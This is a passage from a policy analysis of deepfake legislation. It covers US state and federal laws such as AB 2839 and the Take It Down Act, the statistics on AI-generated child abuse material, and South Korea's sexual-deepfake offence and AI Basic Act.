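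Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California, blocked most of the law two weeks later and struck it down on 29 August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he held that the law singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and it let candidates post labelled deepfakes of themselves but barred most other people from posting them. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect that interest.

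California argued that AB 2839 resembled long-standing rules on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez disagreed because the law applied to content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it protected a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. The state also did not have to show that anyone had relied on the fake or been harmed by it, which a fraud case would require.

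AB 2655 failed for a different reason. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, without deciding the free-speech question. A state law ordering platforms to remove sexual deepfakes could also conflict with Section 230, which Congress was free to override when it wrote the Take It Down Act.

Virginia's law also singles out speech by content, since it applies only to nudity and obscenity, but it does much better on Mendez's other points. It is neutral on political viewpoint, it protects an identifiable person, and the harm happens when the picture circulates. Less restrictive remedies are also less effective for fake nudes. A label saying "this is fake" largely corrects the deception in a campaign video, but it does very little to reduce the harm from a fake nude of a classmate. WashU Law's *Political Media* reports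 that most state election laws require only a label.

Precedent also helped, since the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana had all upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. But those rulings relied heavily on privacy, and a fake reveals no private fact, so they don't settle whether deepfake laws should also be upheld.

Some of the difference may come from who sues. The election laws burdened satirists and large platforms, and Kohls, X, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble all sued. People who want to post fake nudes of other people have no comparable organisations behind them, and usually raise constitutional objections only after an arrest. Ballotpedia's history lists no ruling against a sexual-deepfake law, but this partly reflects a lack of challengers.

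The California rulings also came from a single trial judge. The state appealed in September 2025, and Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reported no decision by late July 2026. Meanwhile, other states kept passing election laws.

### The turn to children

Children became a main subject of these laws in 2023. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a list of statutes on AI-made sexual images, includes four state laws that took effect before that year, all of which concern intimate images or explicit transmissions in general. About twenty of the later entries amend CSAM laws. *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, a tracker by the government relations firm MultiState, identifies 2023 laws in Louisiana and Texas as specifically protecting minors.

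In September 2023 the attorneys general of all fifty states wrote to Congress about AI and child exploitation. They asked for a commission to study the problem and propose ways to prevent AI-made CSAM, Emma Roth reported for The Verge. A House bill to create such a commission followed in April 2024, according to a legal review by the child-protection institute Childlight (2025). The letter probably did more to publicise the issue than to start the legislation, because the Louisiana and Texas laws were already in force before it was sent.

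School cases showed legislators that sexual deepfakes had victims in their own districts. MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes incidents in which fake nudes of high-school girls circulated among their classmates, and parents, school officials and lawmakers demanded new laws. Nine states had laws on sexual deepfakes at that point. In 2024, by MultiState's count, 22 states passed 29 more. In a survey by Thorn, a group that works against child sexual exploitation, one in eight teenagers said they personally knew someone targeted with a deepfake, according to Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025). This figure does not measure the share of teenagers who are victims, since many students may know the same victim.

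The newer laws are often tougher than Virginia's. Michigan's, signed in August 2025, covers making an AI sexual image of a real person without written consent, with penalties up to the felony level, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*. Laws on AI-made CSAM differ on whether the image must show a real child. According to WashU Law, an Arizona law requires an actual minor, while Texas's SB 20 does not. The Texas approach is more vulnerable to a challenge based on the reasoning in *Ashcroft*.

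Ballotpedia, which tracks deepfake bills in every state, has published these counts:

| Date | States with laws on sexual deepfakes | States with laws on political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

In Ryan's July 2026 count, 36 of the 48 states have laws on both CSAM and intimate images of adults, so at least 36 cover AI-made CSAM in some form. Six months earlier, Ballotpedia had counted 18 states with both. New laws may explain part of the increase, but it seems likely that Ballotpedia also changed how it classifies them. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites a narrower count by MultiState, in which 28 states had banned the creation of AI-made CSAM by January 2026.

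Thirty-three states have passed laws on election deepfakes, so state deepfake legislation has not been only about sexual content or children. Of these laws, those in Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect, and California's is blocked.

### What the figures on AI-made CSAM measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of two organisations that campaigners and legislators usually cite on the scale of AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its analysts examine images and decide whether they are criminal under UK law. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, it recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery in 2025, up 154 percent from 193 in 2024. Those reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos, up only 14 percent, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

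Videos account for all of that smaller rise. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its two-year total of about 15,000 items implies that still images fell by around a third, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. That is a sharp increase, though it would look smaller if compared with 2024. The IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports, so they are a poor guide to how much material exists.

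NCMEC's CyberTipline counts reports, most of them from technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number with some connection to generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It also breaks down the last figure, with each category rounded down:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its AI training data | 1.1 million |
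| Other CSAM found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to say how AI was involved | 133,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the reports came from Amazon checking material it planned to train models on. Such scans compare each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It also said it had set the matching threshold loosely, which produced many false positives, so some of the files were probably not CSAM.

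In January 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that companies ticked for new AI images, text requests and old images in training data alike. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg investigated six months later. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that companies decide what to disclose, and that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their fingerprints. The CyberTipline's director called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in an interview carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

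Figures for 2025 cast doubt on Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made CSAM and that reports of it were very low in volume. Excluding Amazon's scans, NCMEC's categories add up to about 330,000 AI-related reports for 2025, roughly five times the total for 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports that involved offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-made CSAM. Some of the growth may come from companies looking harder, and one report can contain many files or none, so even the smaller number isn't a count of new images.

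NCMEC staff labelled 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies flagged only about 11,000 over the same period. The staff figure depends on analysts recognising fakes, which gets harder as the fakes improve.

In Best's account of the missing-children campaign, very large estimates helped build the case for action. The inflated CyberTipline figure came too late to do that for most of the state laws, because 45 states already had one by the month the New York Times published it. In Congress, however, the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI training data cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

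## South Korea's sexual deepfake laws

South Korea's first law on sexual deepfakes came a year after Virginia's. Like Virginia's, it depended on the offender's intent, and it punished the maker of a fake only if he meant to distribute it. The National Assembly dropped that condition in 2024, a month after a scandal over fake nudes of schoolgirls.

### The Nth Room case and the 2020 offence

In the Nth Room case, men running chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram blackmailed women and girls into filming sexual acts, then distributed the recordings along with the victims' personal details. The press reported it in November 2019. The case mainly involved real recordings, but a petition made deepfakes part of the political response.

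The activist group ReSET filed the petition, according to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. By 10 February 2020, the petition had become the first to pass 100,000 signatures on the Assembly's new petition site, Kim Ga-yeon reported in *Telegram n번방 Punishment*. In the petition, ReSET warned that other Telegram rooms traded fake pornography of celebrities and acquaintances, and called the abuse "violence against women".

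Police announced 66 Telegram arrests on 9 February, and the Assembly passed the deepfake amendment on 5 March. Police did not catch Cho Ju-bin, who ran the most notorious of the Telegram rooms, until 16 March, so the greatest public anger came after the vote. In four days, more than two million people signed a petition to name him. The Cabinet approved the amendment on 17 March, and it took effect on 25 June.

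The petition asked for international police cooperation, specialist investigators and strict sentencing guidelines. According to Lee Ji-eun's *Kim Do-eup*, the Speaker sent the first two demands to committees that passed them on to ministries. Only the third went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which responded with the deepfake amendment. Civic groups complained that the Assembly had narrowed the petition and rushed it through, but Kim Do-eup, a member of that committee, denied this. Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well, because lawmakers had already proposed several bills on deepfake pornography and a draft was available when the petition arrived.

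The new Article 14-2 of the sexual crimes act covered anyone who edited or synthesised a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that could cause sexual desire or shame. It has no age limit and does not mention artificial intelligence. Prosecutors had previously relied on defamation and obscenity laws, whose requirements were hard to meet, as Cho and Song noted in *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns*.

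Lawmakers and officials deliberately left out private use. Kim Jong-hwa quoted some of the debate in *The Shadow of the Digital Age*, a column critical of the Assembly. One lawmaker asked whether the state should punish people who enjoyed such videos alone, and the deputy justice minister said that young people often made them on their own computers.

After Cho's arrest, the Assembly passed broader laws. In April 2020 it made possession of illegally filmed sexual recordings a crime, and in February 2021 it criminalised online grooming and authorised undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against minors. Platforms had to remove and block exploitative material or face penalties of up to 3 percent of revenue, according to Lee Gwan-ju's *Awareness and Punishment Have Changed... Yet Blind Spots Remain*. But possessing a deepfake remained legal unless the law treated it as CSAM.

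### Four years of weak enforcement

The most detailed account of how the offence worked in practice is *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a 2025 report by Baek Mi-yeon and Park Bo-ram for a women and family foundation in Gyeonggi province. Of 87 defendants in the first four years, 24 went to prison and 34 received suspended sentences. In 2023 police suspended 38 percent of their investigations under Article 14-2, compared with 11 percent for digital sex crimes in general.

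Baek and Park also summarise a study by Han Min-kyung of 124 trial judgments. Convictions often depended on whether prosecutors could prove a purpose of distribution, which judges interpreted strictly. Most of the fakes were crude edits or defaced photographs rather than sophisticated deepfakes, even though South Koreans commonly call the law a deepfake law.

The state criminology institute's broader evaluation, *Analysis of Changes in Digital Sex Crimes and Evaluation of Policy Implementation* (Kim, Kim and Hong, 2024), found lenient sentencing across digital sex crimes. It reported that mitigating factors often outweighed aggravating ones, particularly when a victim said she did not want the offender punished. Recorded digital sex crimes rose from 7,935 in 2019 to 13,039 in 2021, but the institute attributed the increase to broader definitions of the offences and more active policing.

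### The school cases and the vote of September 2024

In May 2024 the press reported that two Seoul National University graduates had made about 2,000 sexual deepfakes, with 61 victims, including 12 women from the university. In August, journalists found Telegram rooms grouped by university and school, where men and boys submitted photographs of women they knew and received fake pornography in return. One channel had about 227,000 users, according to Bartolozzi et al. (2025). On 25 August a list of schools with suspected victims spread online.

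The education ministry had received 196 deepfake reports from schools for the year by 27 August. Ten days later the total was 434, with 617 victims, including 588 students and 27 teachers. Lawmakers introduced 28 deepfake bills in about a week, 18 of them to amend the sexual crimes act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations*.

The Assembly passed a combined bill on 26 September by 241 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The two main parties were fighting over vetoed broadcasting and labour bills in the same session. Baek and Park set out the old and new versions of Article 14-2:

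| Conduct | 2020 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual fake | Up to 5 years in prison, if meant for distribution | Up to 7 years, whatever the purpose |
| Distributing it | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing it | No offence | Up to 3 years |

Courts can impose a fine instead of prison for every offense except distribution for profit. The maximum fine is 50 million won for making or distributing a deepfake and 30 million won, then about $22,500, for possessing or viewing one. The new penalties match those for secretly filmed sexual images.

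### The dispute over "knowingly"

The day before the vote, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee inserted the word "knowingly" into the clause on possession and viewing. Members feared police might investigate people who had stored or opened a file without realising what it was, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). Others objected that the word fitted badly with existing law. When the bill reached the floor, the opposition proposed deleting the word, and the Assembly agreed.

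Press accounts of the enacted law conflict. Two English-language stories on the news portal Daum, *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) and *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation* (2024), said that the law exempts people who view the material unknowingly. The enacted text contains no such exemption. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that courts can now punish someone who did not know the video was a deepfake.

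That second conclusion is probably wrong too. South Korea's Criminal Act generally does not punish people who are unaware of the facts that make their conduct a crime, unless a statute makes an exception, and Article 14-2 makes none. The neighbouring clause on secretly filmed images also lacks the word "knowingly". The deletion therefore probably changed less than either side suggested, though an explicit knowledge requirement might have made it easier for suspects to plead ignorance.

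### Victims and suspects

Police recorded 31 offences under Article 14-2 in 2020, 259 in 2021, 170 in 2022, 168 in 2023 and 550 in 2024. They separately counted 180 reports in 2023 and 964 in the first ten months of 2024. The two counts use different methods, so the second doesn't update the first. Publicity may explain some of the jump in 2024, since victims had more reason to think police would act.

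Between January and 25 October 2024, police caught 506 sexual deepfake suspects, of whom 411 were teenagers or younger, including 78 below the age of criminal responsibility. Teenagers had also made up more than 60 percent of suspects in each of the three previous years. The September law raised maximum prison terms, but most offenders are minors, and many of them will never face an adult sentence. Such offenders fit poorly into Schneider and Ingram's categories.

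Victims' ages are more evenly spread. The national support centre helped 1,807 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, and 97 percent were female. About 46 percent were teenagers or younger, and another 46 percent were in their twenties. In the first eight months of the year, 288 of the 781 victims who sought help, or 37 percent, were minors, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024). The share of young victims appears to have risen after the school cases became public, though the age groups may not match exactly.

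### Violence against women, or against children

Women's organisations had campaigned against digital sex crimes well before the school cases. In the late 2010s, thousands of women marched against secret filming under the slogan "My life is not your porn". Human Rights Watch's *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021) took its title from the slogan and classed both faked and secretly filmed images as gender-based violence. In January 2021, a petition to the president's office called for tough punishment for deepfakes of female celebrities (The Korea Times, 2021).

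In 2024 the same movement supported tougher laws but disliked how the public discussed them. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* describes activists' frustration that the outrage centred on schoolgirls and neglected adult women. They also criticised the education ministry for not treating the cases as a gendered problem. President Yoon Suk Yeol had campaigned on the claim that structural gender inequality no longer existed, so it was easier to agree with the government on child protection. Some groups described the abuse as both a child protection issue and a gendered one. In September 2024 a church council, the YWCA and a youth centre took part in an emergency forum on "deepfake sexual violence" (Korean YWCA, *딥페이크 성폭력 사태 관련 한국교회 긴급토론회*, 2024).

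The timing suggests that child victims sped up the legislation. The university case in May had dozens of identifiable adult victims and exposed the same gaps in the law, but the rush of bills came only after the school list in August. The rush may also have come because a newly elected Assembly took office on 30 May and the August revelations involved far more people. Police powers are better evidence. From September 2021, police could go undercover to investigate digital sex crimes against children. The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024) reported that the Assembly did not extend this power to cases with adult victims until November 2024, with 272 of 273 members in favour.

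When a sexual deepfake of a child does not legally count as CSAM, the child's protection depends on Article 14-2, the general offence that also covers adults. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) ruled on a man who had put a real minor's face on a naked woman's body. The court held that a composite does not show an actual child "appearing" in it. A composite can still be CSAM if it depicts sexual conduct by a figure clearly recognisable as a minor, but this image did not meet that test, so the man was guilty under Article 14-2 instead. The penalty for making CSAM is much heavier, at least five years in prison.

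### The AI Basic Act

The Assembly regulated election deepfakes as well as sexual ones before it passed a general AI law. In December 2023 it banned deepfakes in election campaigns during the 90 days before a vote, punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

The general law, the AI Basic Act, passed on 26 December 2024, three months after the sexual deepfake bill, and took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products using it, not to people who use those products. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI, label its output, and clearly disclose realistic synthetic audio, images and video. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending, must also manage its risks and provide for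 human oversight.

The Act also covers frontier models. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same as California's, and adds other conditions. The developer of a system that exceeds the threshold and meets those conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, the same as the maximum fine for viewing a sexual deepfake. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

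The deepfake debate probably had little influence on the frontier provisions. General AI bills had been before the Assembly since 2020, and a merged version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, well before the school cases. The debate more plausibly influenced the labelling rules. Baek and Park list AI risk management among the victim-protection tasks in the government's deepfake plan of November 2024, when the Act was close to passage. But labels do little to help someone depicted in a fake nude, and the Act has no specific ban on nudification tools. South Korea thus imposed prison terms on individual users and mild administrative duties on AI companies, much as Schneider and Ingram would predict if technology companies count as advantaged.

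### The 2026 bill on fictional people

Article 14-2 applies only to sexual deepfakes of real people made against their will. A court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nude images in a Telegram room, after his lawyer argued that the women in them did not exist. The evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims, according to Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*.

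Huh Young and nine other members of the ruling Democratic Party responded with a bill covering sexual AI images of fictional people whom viewers could mistake for real ones. The penalties would be the same as for deepfakes of real people, including up to three years in prison for possession or viewing. In August 2026 the bill was before a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee.

Baek and Park wanted the law to cover AI images that depict a particular real person without using any original photograph of her. Huh's bill goes well beyond that. The child-protection statute already covers sexual depictions of fictional figures who are clearly recognisable as minors, and distributing obscene images online already carries up to a year in prison. The bill would therefore mainly affect realistic pornography of adults who do not exist, and it would apply even to people who only watch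 it.

It is unclear whom that would protect. The sponsors mainly argue that prosecutors struggle to prove a case when they cannot identify a real victim. In 2002, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about virtual images of children.

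## The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also gave online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request, a rule the British government later proposed to copy. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, on a site run by NCMEC, describes it as one of the first American laws specifically about harms from generative AI. (NCMEC's own Take It Down service, which helps people remove images of themselves from before they turned 18, is separate.)

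### Two school cases and two attempts

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used software to make ordinary photographs of several high-school girls look like nudes, and posted them on Snapchat from an anonymous account. The school district could not act because the incident had happened off school grounds, and the parents could not get the sheriff's office to act. Texas had a law on deepfake videos, but it did not cover altered photographs. Three of the girls moved to another district. The pictures stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted Snapchat, which removed them within an hour.

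In the same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had made fake nudes of them. The victims' families called for a federal law at a hearing in June 2024, as Miers recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Cruz introduced the bill that month with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

The Aledo case had identifiable victims and a gap in the law, the two conditions that the "victims came first" explanation requires. Cruz complained that Snapchat evidently knew how to remove the pictures but had done so only when a senator called. The remedy that follows directly from his complaint is a legal deadline for platforms.

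In September 2024 Cruz tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, objected. He then negotiated changes to which sites the bill covered and how they must inform users, and became a co-sponsor. The Senate passed the revised bill in December. House leaders put it into a large government funding package, but that package failed in a dispute over other matters. The shorter replacement left the bill out, so it expired when that Congress ended.

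Cruz had missed what Kingdon calls a policy window, but another opened less than a month later. He reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February. The House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April, with Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison voting against it. LegisLetter's *S. 146* records that the House voted on a motion to suspend the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and allows no floor amendments. President Trump signed the bill on 19 May.

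### What the crime covers

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has one offence for real intimate images and another for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. An obvious cartoon does not qualify. Nudity is enough to make an image intimate, so the Act covers fake nudes of teenagers that could fall outside federal CSAM law.

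The tests for adults and minors differ:

| | Adult in the image | Minor in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A fake: published without consent. A real image: taken or obtained where the person could expect privacy | Irrelevant |
| Purpose or effect | The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone |
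| Other conditions | The person had not voluntarily exposed the content in a public or commercial setting, and it is not a matter of public concern | None |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

The adult test avoids the main weakness of Virginia's law, because psychological, financial or reputational harm to the person depicted is enough, whatever the publisher's motive. The minor test drops most of the other conditions but is narrower in one respect: it always requires a bad purpose, so harm alone is not enough. A teenager who posts a fake of a classmate as a joke, for example, might deny any intent to humiliate her.

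Both offences require someone to "publish" the image using an online service, so making a fake and keeping it is not a crime under the Act. The offences also exclude images that already count as CSAM or as obscene images of children, which carry heavier penalties under other laws.

The act's criminal provisions probably do little about cases like Aledo and Westfield, where the suspects were students, because federal law normally leaves offenders under 18 to state authorities. The removal duty helps those victims more, because it applies regardless of who posted the picture.

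### From a request to a penalty

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. That duty covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' posts, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email, internet access providers, and services, such as news sites, that mostly select their own content.

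Suppose that a sixteen-year-old finds a fake nude of herself on a video-sharing app on Monday morning. She or a parent sends the company a written request at nine o'clock. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the four things it must contain:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information to find the image, such as a link;
3. a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual;
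4. contact details.

A person does not need an account on a platform to ask it to remove an image. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to tell the person who made it whether the image was removed and, if not, why.

The company has until nine on Wednesday to remove the picture. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. Nobody yet knows what a court would consider reasonable, but the FTC's guidance is stricter and tells platforms they must find and remove duplicates. A cropped or recoloured version may not count as an identical copy, in which case she would have to send another request.

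If the picture is still up after Wednesday, she can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The Act does not let her sue the company. The FTC decides whether to investigate, and a failure to "reasonably comply" counts as a breach of a trade rule, for which a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations. If each ignored request is one, a company that ignored twenty could face penalties of up to about $1.06 million. The money would go to the government, not to the girl.

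The classmate who posted the picture could face a criminal charge, and the app could face a penalty. The Act imposes no duties on the company that made the nudification tool, or on the developer of the underlying model, for having made them. Neither has to block sexual requests, filter training data or test a model before release. Entman's account of framing predicts this, since the story told about Aledo was about a cruel student and a slow platform, with the software as a minor detail. Minnesota has since tried to ban nudification technology itself, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block that law, according to Masnick (2026).

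### What the supporters gained

Cruz generally favoured light regulation of AI, and the Act gave him a popular law against technology companies' negligence without restricting AI development. Klobuchar had been trying since 2022 to make publishing NCII a federal crime. Her bill, the SHIELD Act, passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House, and the criminal half of Take It Down achieved most of that bill's purpose. For Melania Trump, the Act continued her campaign against cyberbullying from her husband's first term. She publicly promoted it and added her signature at the White House ceremony. Her support probably also made it politically risky for House Republicans to delay the bill a second time.

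NCMEC, the National Organization for Women and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill too. So did Meta, Snap, TikTok and IBM. This is less surprising than it looks. Unlike the three bills that stalled between 2020 and 2024, Take It Down has a single federal enforcer and no private lawsuits, and it applies only to one kind of image after someone has reported it. It also protects a platform from claims over good-faith removals. Large platforms already had staff and software for handling such reports, so the new cost to them was small compared with the cost to a small forum run by volunteers. (The FTC can enforce the duty against non-profit organisations, which are normally outside its authority.)

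The Act does not amend Section 230, but when two federal statutes conflict, courts normally follow the later and more specific one. Congress had therefore put a duty on platforms after years of failing to do so, though the duty was much lighter than those in the stalled bills.

### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital-rights groups, supported the fight against NCII but opposed the removal system because they expected people to use it against lawful material. Copyright law has had a similar system since 1998, and people have long abused it to remove criticism. Unlike the Take It Down Act, however, copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and allows lawsuits over knowingly false claims.

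Supporters can answer that a request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, and that the duty covers only intimate images of the person asking, so a platform may ignore a politician who demands the removal of an unflattering cartoon. These limits help less with legal pornography or a news photograph that includes nudity, because a moderator may be unable to find out within two days whether the person consented. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. The Act explicitly protects a platform that removes too much, while one that refuses a request in good faith can only argue that it complied "reasonably". The safest policy for a platform is therefore to remove nearly everything reported. It will be hard to measure how much lawful material is removed as a result, because the Act does not require platforms to publish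 how many requests they receive or refuse.

The same groups feared that the duty to remove images would push companies to weaken the encryption of messages, as critics had feared with EARN IT. Congress exempted email but not messaging apps, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services covered. The Act's wording partly addresses this concern, because the duty applies to an image "published on" the platform, which may not describe a private message, and requires only reasonable efforts to remove copies that the company knows about. A court could easily accept these arguments, but Congress could have settled the question by exempting messaging apps too.

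In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners and told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, because nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for laws against NCII for more than a decade, argued that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore victims, while others could be overwhelmed by false reports. It also objected to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves, which a man might invoke after posting a video of himself with a former partner.

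The removal duty is the same for every platform, and the FTC must go to court to collect a penalty, where the company can defend itself. These safeguards are a fair answer to the fear that the FTC will harass its critics, but they don't prevent it from choosing not to act against a favoured company. If it does so, nobody else can act under this law, because neither victims nor state attorneys general can enforce the removal duty. Of the three problems, this one seems the hardest to fix without new legislation.

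### Enforcement so far

The first cases under the Act were criminal. On 7 April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio said in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that it believed this was the first conviction under the Act. Strahler had harassed at least six women with real and faked nude images, and sent fake pornographic videos of one victim to her co-workers. He had also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

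In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act can account for only a small part of that term, since its maximum is two or three years per offence and the other two crimes were already illegal before 2025. It did fill a gap for the adult victims, because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and the Act placed no duties on the companies behind them. *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported experts' warnings that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

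The next known cases mostly concern famous women. On 20 May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, with publishing deepfake pornography of about 140 women between them. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). In June the government seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had carried hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of celebrities, politicians and royalty. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey) describes the seizure as the first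 of a domain under the Act.

The victims in these cases are very different from the schoolgirls whose families asked for the law, possibly because federal investigators can find prolific public websites more easily than pictures passed around a school.

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened its complaint site that day, after writing to 15 companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. A day later the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images on their sites. It said the letters were not a formal finding that the companies had broken the law. A company that added a request form and honoured valid requests could continue to sell fake nudes without breaching the removal duty.

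No FTC lawsuit under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026. Six months is a short time to collect complaints, investigate and go to court, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence of neglect. But reminder letters do not test the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's prediction. Nudification firms have little political support, so a better test would be how the FTC responds to repeated complaints about a large platform with close ties to the White House.

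### The DEFIANCE Act

A second federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue people who knowingly make a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, share it, request and receive it, or hold it intending to share it. It would therefore cover people who make a deepfake but never publish it, whom the Take It Down Act does not cover. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims could claim either actual damages or $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years to sue from the day they discover the image or turn eighteen, whichever is later. Congress had already created a federal right to sue over real intimate images in 2022.

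Some critics of the Take It Down Act support the DEFIANCE Act. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* calls for its passage, describing it as a way to protect victims without threatening lawful speech, and links to an endorsement by the Center for Democracy and Technology. These critics thus objected to the earlier law because it pressures platforms to delete material, and they accept liability for the person who made it. The bill has the same weakness as California's AB 602, since a victim still has to identify the person responsible, and a teenage classmate is unlikely to have $150,000.

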